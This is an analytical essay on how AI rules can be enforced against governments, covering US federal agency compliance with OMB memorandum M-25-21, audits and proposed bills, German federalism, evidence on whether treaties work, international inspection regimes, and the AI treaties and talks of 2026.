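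The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it and write an impact assessment. The agency must also monitor it for harm, train the people who run it, build in a way to limit damage if it fails, let people appeal, and collect feedback from users. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do all this for existing systems, and had to stop using any that fell short.

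On that last point, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 is stricter than the EU's AI Act, which lets a public body go ahead whatever its impact assessment finds. But the Act is a law that regulators and courts outside the agency can apply. The memorandum is an instruction from the president's staff to federal departments, and OMB states in it that it creates no rights for the public.

Agencies have several lawful ways to avoid the rules. Small pilot projects are exempt. An official can also decide that a system is not high-impact, even if OMB presumes that systems of its type are. And each agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer has to renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and publish a summary. The officer's job also includes promoting the adoption of AI, which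 is a reason to want the system running.

By statute, agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence services must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the growth comes from a change in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 because it began to include research projects.

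About 12% of the entries are high-impact, which is roughly 430. Under Biden's broader categories the share had been about 16%. NASA's new research entries explain some of the fall, but leaving them out raises the 2025 figure only to about 13.5%. Agencies also listed 110 uses that OMB's categories presumed to be high-impact but that officials had decided were not. So of the systems that started out in or near the strict category, about one in five escaped it:

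110 ÷ (430 + 110) ≈ 20%.

Many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it is hard to judge whether AI is the principal basis when a system informs a human decision, and that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the process at all. The AI Act's exemption for systems that only prepare material for a human has a similar weakness.

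### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies whether they had met the deadline. It reported a wide range of answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems already in use, some of which help doctors to review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to development or retired them.
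- The Energy Department relabelled its two high-impact systems in use as not high-impact, which freed them from the rules.
- NASA said that its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, while its own inventory recorded that nobody had finished the independent review.
- The departments of Justice and Homeland Security published no update and did not reply.

The silence of the last two matters most because they run much of federal law enforcement. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department was in a partial shutdown of more than 50 days at the time, which may explain some of the delay. But agencies had been working on similar rules since March 2024, and M-25-21 gave them a year's notice.

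Agencies rarely used the waivers. The Energy Department reported one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that it did not class as high-impact. An agency that can relabel a system as not high-impact has little need to ask for a waiver, which it would have to justify in public.

Inspectors general can test what agencies report about themselves. For example, in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), the USDA Office of Inspector General examined 82 AI uses in operation at the Agriculture Department. Of these, 73 had no authorisation to operate, the security approval that the department requires for every computer system. The department had also missed three of the M-25-21 requirements that the inspectors checked, including the April deadline for high-impact AI.

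The inspectors then chose eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, and asked for evidence that officials had assessed them. The department either had not assessed them or had not documented the assessments. It also could not show that its inventory was complete, because it relied on staff to report their own systems once a year. If a department has never classified its systems, outsiders cannot conclude from an inventory with few high-impact entries that it has few high-impact systems.

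The department agreed to all four of the inspectors' recommendations and promised to act on them by the end of December 2026. None of the four was to switch off a system, although M-25-21 requires agencies to switch off high-impact systems that do not comply. An inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order them, and the job is not secure. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Agriculture Department's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

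The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected, because it works for Congress and the president cannot remove its head. In 2026 GAO found that the tax agency's inventory left out several AI tools that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) covers how agencies buy AI. OMB wants agencies to share what they learn in a database run by the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. Four agencies, including the General Services Administration, told the auditors that they were not prepared to do so because their policies did not require them to record lessons, FedScoop reported.

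Both kinds of auditor found that agencies were more often disorganised than defiant, which fits the management view. The relabelling seems to fit the enforcement view better. Given Konisky and Teodoro's finding that public bodies break rules more often than firms, one would expect both disorganisation and relabelling.

### Would the 2026 bills bind the government?

Congress debated several AI safety bills in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would make large developers undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The July version would also let a federal official suspend a model's development or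 deployment, according to Policy Gradients.

Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) later counted three major proposals: Trahan's revised version of FRONTIER, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

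All of these duties fall on the companies that develop AI. As described in published accounts, none of the three proposals would require a police force, a benefits agency or a border service to test the AI it uses. They would help indirectly, since agencies could not buy a model that the regulator had blocked. But the regulator would not examine how an agency used a model that passed.

A federal laboratory that trained its own model might count as a developer, depending on the law's definitions. After the Fernald ruling, though, a court would be unlikely to let anyone fine the laboratory unless the law explicitly named the United States.

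The Senate's other efforts had the same focus. A negotiating draft in September combined a duty of care for AI firms, a power to block models, and an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another measure would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, enforce disclosure rules against certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Days later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

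In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and no override of stronger state laws. The letter does not cover the government's own use of AI.

Even if a later bill covered federal agencies, a regulator inside the Commerce Department could not enforce it against them for long if the president objected. Under the Justice Department's theory, the regulator could not sue another department, and the president could dismiss its head. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June 2026 draft from which FRONTIER grew would have let the Commerce Secretary appoint the director of the federal AI testing centre. Even that minor official would therefore have answered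 to a cabinet member.

Congress could also once protect a regulator's leaders by giving them fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for serious cause. The Supreme Court ended that option for most agencies on 29 June 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners and the heads of many other independent agencies at will, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). The majority reasoned that the commission "unquestionably exercises executive power", as quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* (2026). The Court had already let Trump dismiss members of the boards that oversee labour relations, civil service appeals and product safety, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

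In a separate ruling the same day, the Court sided with a governor of the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, because the administration had not given her the chance to argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The ruling is narrow, and an AI regulator that blocks models and fines companies looks much more like the FTC than like a central bank.

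Enforcement therefore has to come from outside the executive branch, and the 1992 act offers a model. A bill could write the practices in M-25-21 into statute, state that fines apply to the United States, and let the president exempt a named system for a year at a time with a report to Congress. States would be weaker enforcers for AI than they are for hazardous waste. A state inspector can walk around a dump, but Homeland Security's software may run in a data centre across the country. States also had hazardous-waste programmes with trained inspectors before 1992, and they have nothing comparable for AI.

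Private lawsuits may be more practical. Since 1976 the Administrative Procedure Act has let people sue the federal government for remedies other than money when an agency has harmed them. If the testing rule were a statute, a woman who lost her disability benefits after an untested system flagged her could ask a judge to set the decision aside. She could try that now, but the agency could reply that M-25-21 gives her no rights. Even with a statute, she would need to find out that a system was involved, which the inventory and the right of appeal are supposed to make possible.

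### Germany

Germany's constitution requires the 16 states, or Länder, to carry out most federal laws with their own officials, an arrangement that *Printz* forbids in the United States. A federal law can therefore put state authorities in charge of supervising AI, although since 2006 it may not assign new tasks directly to towns.

Germany's federal government has formal powers over a state that applies federal law badly, but it has hardly used them. It can complain and ask the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments sit, to find that the state has broken the law. The states then judge one of their own, much as member states do in the EU's Council. The constitution also permits "federal coercion" against a state that neglects its duties, again with the Bundesrat's consent, but no federal government has ever used it. Financial pressure is more usable in EU cases, because a 2006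 constitutional amendment makes whichever level of government caused a breach pay for it. If the Court of Justice fined Germany over a breach by a state's police, that state would pay.

Courts have done more to restrain the states. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court found that laws in Hesse and Hamburg gave police too much freedom to run automated analysis across their databases. Hesse's police did this with software from the American company Palantir. The court annulled Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own. People affected by a law can bring a case like this directly to the constitutional court, without waiting for a prosecutor.

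Federal agencies in Germany can also face one another in court. The federal data protection commissioner supervises ministries, the federal police and the intelligence services, and EU law protects the office's independence. In February 2023 the commissioner ordered the government's Press Office to shut down its Facebook page because of how the platform collected visitors' data. The Press Office sued, and in July 2025 an administrative court in Cologne ruled in its favour. In the United States, the president would have settled such a dispute between federal agencies.

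## Treaties between states, including rivals

When a state breaks a treaty, usually no court can fine it, but the other parties can complain, send inspectors, cut off trade or leave the treaty themselves. Researchers have found that, on average, this kind of pressure worked poorly under older treaties.

### How often treaties work

Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer at York University in Toronto, led the broadest study, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Over ten years his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as he recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the team ended up analysing 53 treaties, his co-author Mathieu Poirier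 explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

To compare studies of outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team used Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error. A small effect can have a high Z if it is estimated precisely, so the method can show which kinds of treaty had detectable effects, but not which had large ones.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, finds that trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. It also compares four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency rules, and enforcement clauses that provide for penalties such as fines or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement clauses were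 associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without them, perhaps because a government can retaliate on its own by raising a tariff.

Treaties negotiated in small groups also did better than those negotiated by hundreds of countries. Researchers found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations, and the attention they bring, may change governments' behaviour more than the later legal steps.

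The study covers about one in 4,700 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist, and researchers tend to choose prominent ones. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. However, every UN member except the United States has ratified it, so researchers have had very few countries outside it for comparison. The finding on enforcement clauses is also open to doubt because governments choose whether to accept them, and Downs and colleagues would expect them to do so mainly where they already plan to comply. Even so, the finding is discouraging for AI diplomacy, which has so far produced mostly transparency, reporting and oversight measures.

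### States that would have complied anyway

A long dispute over an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule concerns whether treaties change how governments behave or merely attract the ones that already behave well. Members that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, for example by refusing to sell dollars to an importer. Acceptance is voluntary and irrevocable, and the IMF neither rewards members for accepting nor punishes them for refusing, so any effect must come from the promise itself.

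From 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the rule restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for countries that had not. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, adjusted for differences between the two groups and still found that acceptance made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compared this to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If only the sick take it, comparing them with the others will not show whether it works. Among countries that eventually accepted Article VIII, the share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% in the four years before they signed. IMF staff encouraged this order of events by asking members to remove their restrictions first and sign afterwards. von Stein therefore built a model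 in which hidden factors, such as a government's commitment to open markets, could affect both signing and later behaviour. Her estimate of the treaty's effect was about 13 points, and she concluded that the legal commitment did little by itself.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that expects consequences for breaking a promise has reason to reform before making it, so the treaty may cause part of the improvement before signing. They also argued that other modelling choices explained most of the gap between the two estimates. When they kept von Stein's model but removed its allowance for hidden factors, the estimated effect for a country one year past its last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points.

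They then paired signatories with non-signatories that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and were similar in wealth, trade and membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a plausible range of 3.9 to 43.1. Only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories had a close enough match. Countries in the matched group had hardly reduced their restrictions before signing, so the result probably applies best to countries that signed first and reformed later. Matching also cannot correct for unmeasured motives. The promise probably changed some governments' behaviour, but it is uncertain by how much.

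It will also be hard to tell whether an AI treaty changes what its members do. If they test their models more than other countries do, they may have joined because they were already testing. Evaluators will need to know what each government did in the years before it signed, so somebody has to start recording that now.

### Inspecting a government's regulators

Four international systems already check governments' conduct on dangerous or sensitive matters.

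| System | What inspectors check | What a bad result can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety audits | The state's aviation regulator | A public warning and a freeze on new routes |
| Financial Action Task Force | Laws against money laundering and how well they work | A place on a public list, which investors notice |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and sites | A report to the UN Security Council, and possibly sanctions |
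| Chemical weapons inspections | Declared stocks and chemical plants | Loss of voting rights, and possibly a report to the UN |

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has audited states since 1999. Its auditors examine each state's regulator, not its airlines, and check whether the country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a sound licensing system. The agency publishes the share of its requirements that each country meets. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" resources for AI authorities but has no comparable way to measure them.

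The US Federal Aviation Administration has run its own assessments of foreign regulators since 1992, using the UN aviation agency's standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. India failed in January 2014, hired more inspectors, and passed 14 months later. Mexico failed in 2021 and changed its aviation law before passing in 2023.

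Thailand took more than nine years, from December 2015 to April 2025, to reverse its US downgrade. Its national airline had stopped flying to the United States shortly before the downgrade, so the freeze had little effect. The UN agency's warning about Thailand, issued in June 2015, did more damage because Japan, South Korea and China had begun to refuse new Thai flights. Thailand cleared that warning in about 28 months. The four episodes suggest that governments fix their regulators faster when their own companies are losing business, but they are too few to prove it, and some faults may have been harder to fix than others.

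The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. Officials from other governments assess each country's laws and results, and a country with serious gaps goes on what journalists call the grey list until it completes an agreed plan. South Africa went on the list in February 2023 and came off it in October 2025 after completing 22 tasks.

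Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but it makes banks and investors more cautious. In the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold estimated from data on 89 emerging and developing countries that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Some of that drop may reflect other bad news that came at the same time. Under the usual formula, ignoring an EU judgment for two years would bring a fine of 0.0013% of GDP, which looks trivial by comparison, even though lost investment is not the same as lost income. The political scientist Julia Morse reports that listed governments passed laws against terrorist financing sooner than unlisted ones.

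It is less clear that these laws reduced crime. In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. The task force also lists some governments more readily than others. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but through 2025 its members would not agree to list the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

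Banks react to the grey list partly because they can face heavy fines for handling illicit money. No industry faces quite the same liability over AI. A cloud company would not charge Kenya more because Kenya's AI regulator was short of staff, unless another law made the company liable. The aviation model is easier to copy, since any country with a market that others want to enter can decide whom to let in.

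### Nuclear material and chemical stocks

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to build weapons. They measure stocks, compare the results with the state's records, and install seals and cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so it knows what size of discrepancy to look for. AI has no equivalent quantity. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Inspectors could count specialised chips, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or run an ordinary chatbot.

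Counting declared material also failed to find secret nuclear programmes. Iraq ran one before 1991 while inspectors visited its declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency later wrote an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, but states can decline to sign it. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

Punishment for breaking the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has depended on what other governments were prepared to do. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, despite sanctions and negotiations. On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.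 Israel and the United States made their own decisions to attack, and the treaty did not provide for the attacks.

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left. Most of the other members probably never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty works. The five recognised powers accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. A treaty that lets today's leading AI states keep their most capable systems would probably attract the complaint non-nuclear states have made for decades, that the rules bind only the weak.

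The 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention has the best record on declared weapons. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the latest date the treaty allowed. Inspectors also visit about 240 ordinary chemical plants each year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool is the "challenge" inspection, which any member can demand at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. No government has ever requested one, even after Russian agents used a nerve agent in England in 2018. A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. If a country passed a similar law for an AI treaty, its government could keep inspectors out of the laboratories that most worry its rivals.

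Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. In April 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia had shielded Syria at the Security Council, where it has a veto. By contrast, an aviation regulator in Washington or an investor in London can act against a government without a vote by other states.

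### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues (2023) apply the aviation and banking models to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an international organisation that would set minimum standards for how governments oversee AI developers, audit each government against them, and certify the countries that pass. The organisation would not inspect companies. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries inputs such as advanced chips. The scheme would not cover military AI.

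Auditing the regulator suits governments that would never let foreign inspectors read their companies' code. It also leaves each country free to write its own rules, provided they meet the minimum. Countries would need that freedom. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost every jurisdiction in its sample addressed the same four functions in similar terms, but with widely different designs. Only the EU and South Korea combined their definition of the models they regulate with a numerical threshold. Fifteen others relied on a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Auditors would have to judge whether such different laws gave equal protection.

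The scheme would have the familiar problems of paper compliance and missing staff. In June 2026, two-thirds of EU states would have failed even a basic test of whether they had named the authorities that the AI Act requires. Certified EU states could not block goods from uncertified ones, because the EU is a single market. The organisation would have to certify the EU as a whole, leaving Brussels to deal with the laggards through its existing slow procedures.

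Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import ban, because a customs form does not show, for example, whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. The ban could start with AI services and products that contain a model, whose suppliers are easier to identify, but it would then cover fewer of the goods it is meant to reach. Poor countries might fail the audit because they lack inspectors, as small states have failed aviation audits, and lose trade over AI they do not develop. The organisation could help them build a regulator and ask less of countries without large developers.

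A more serious difficulty is that the strongest AI states could ignore the organisation. The United States and China develop most of the leading models and have large home markets. In the tariff model that Downs and colleagues used, a threat works only if the threatened state would lose enough when cooperation ends. An uncertified United States would lose some exports, but the countries refusing its AI services might lose more, since many of their companies depend on those services. The American government could also retaliate with tariffs.

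Supporters can point to the chip industry. Taiwanese factories make almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and they rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. If the Netherlands and Taiwan joined, an uncertified country might lose its chip supply. But American companies design most of those chips, the United States has used its influence to restrict what ASML sells to China, and Taiwan depends on American protection. Threatening to cut off chips could therefore put pressure on China with American support, but it would hardly work against the United States.

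The chemical weapons treaty offers a more hopeful precedent. By October 1996, enough other countries had ratified it for it to take effect the following April. Its rules restricted trade in certain chemicals with non-members, so staying out would have cost American companies sales, and the American chemical industry lobbied the Senate to approve it. The United States ratified four days before the treaty took effect. However, the treaty required less of the United States than a limit on AI would. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile in the 1980s, whereas both Washington and Beijing want more frontier AI.

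Pressure from a club of smaller countries is therefore unlikely to bind the two leaders unless they also want to restrain each other. Between rivals, the main penalty for a breach is that the other side stops complying. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. Five years of complaints changed nothing, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The threat to leave deters cheating only while both sides prefer to keep the deal and each can detect what the other is doing. Inspectors would help, but a rival inspecting a secret laboratory would face the same problems as a government's own watchdogs, with much less trust.

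### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius the only binding treaty devoted to AI and human rights. Unlike most AI law, it applies first to governments. Each party must apply it to AI used by public authorities and by private bodies acting for them. For other private companies, each party declares whether it will apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures".

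Article 3 allows a party to leave out activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law as calling the convention's principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats". The article gives the security clause as a prime example, since in tense times a government can call almost anything national security.

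Each party to the convention must set up an independent oversight body with enough powers, expertise and resources, much as the AI Act requires of EU states. Each party must also report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes. Under Article 29, parties in a dispute must negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. No court hears cases under the convention and nobody can impose a fine. The conference can restrict the participation of a party that the Council of Europe has expelled for seriously violating the Council's basic principles, but that penalty is for the country's conduct as a whole rather than its AI in particular.

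The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. By mid-June 2026 it had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* recorded only one ratification by the end of that month, from the EU, which is not a member state. The convention still needed four more, at least three of them from member states.

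The EU's ratification illustrates von Stein's point about screening. In its declaration, the EU said that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed, so the convention requires little new of it in that area. The convention could still matter inside the EU, because agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states as EU law. The Commission could in principle open infringement cases over the parts of the convention that fall within the EU's powers, which would provide enforcement that the treaty itself lacks. Countries outside the EU, such as Norway and Japan, would face no comparable enforcement.

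### The other agreements and talks of 2026

Governments launched several AI initiatives in 2026, but hardly any of them create duties that another state could enforce.

| Arrangement | What it asks of governments | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on AI that is safe, fair and beneficial | No penalty announced |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion | Nothing |
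| Finnish-Norwegian call | Common standards, shared incident reports, and exploring a new institution | Nothing |
| Paris declaration | Testing of powerful models and warnings about serious incidents | A broken political pledge |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | No new duty unless the states agree on one | Nothing so far |

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, names China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. The organisation's aims are broad enough for almost any government to accept, and the report mentions no inspections or penalties. The organisation could add these later, as the IAEA did when it expanded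 its inspections, but China would have to accept them at home to persuade other countries to do so.

The UN General Assembly created its Global Dialogue in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts. It scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The dialogue covers only non-military AI and cannot give orders. It includes both the United States and China, and its membership is wider than that of any other forum in the table. American support is thin. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, while 117 voted in favor.

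Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. In it, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

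Twenty-six countries had joined the call by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), though Uuk's October count was 22. The United States and China were not among them. Kazakhstan signed both this call and the Shanghai agreement, so a country can belong to both groups.

The proposed institution could call a meeting, but the proposal does not mention penalties or settle who would detect that a model had crossed a threshold. If companies and governments report it themselves, the institution will learn least about the projects that governments most want to hide. A right to inspect would be more useful. Experience with the chemical weapons treaty suggests that inspections should be routine, because governments are reluctant to accuse one another.

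Some signatories need to make changes at home. Estonia had not named either kind of AI authority required by EU law by June. The United Arab Emirates, whose foreign minister signed, would have to open Abu Dhabi's state-funded model developer to independent testers. The call could still be useful if it leads such governments to accept outside evaluators before any treaty requires them to.

*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November 2026 to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to work together on AI security and international governance in the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). If Hoffman's results apply to AI, small groups like this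 one may be able to agree on more than the whole UN can. However, a statement of intent normally has no legal force, and neither country is the one the other most needs to restrain.

Only the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, deal mainly with military uses. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. The UN secretary-general asked states to agree on a binding treaty by 2026, and the negotiators' mandate ran until the convention's review conference that November. The negotiators work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Russia voted against a 2024 General Assembly resolution on these weapons that 166 states supported.

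The negotiators' drafts have focused on keeping human judgment and control over attacks, and on ruling out weapons that soldiers could not use lawfully. Each government would review its own weapons. The drafts do not create an inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons, and inspectors would find violations hard to detect. Laboratories can identify the residues that chemical weapons leave, but a drone that waits for a human to approve each attack may look exactly like one that does not, and its owner could switch it from one mode to the other with a software update after the inspectors left.
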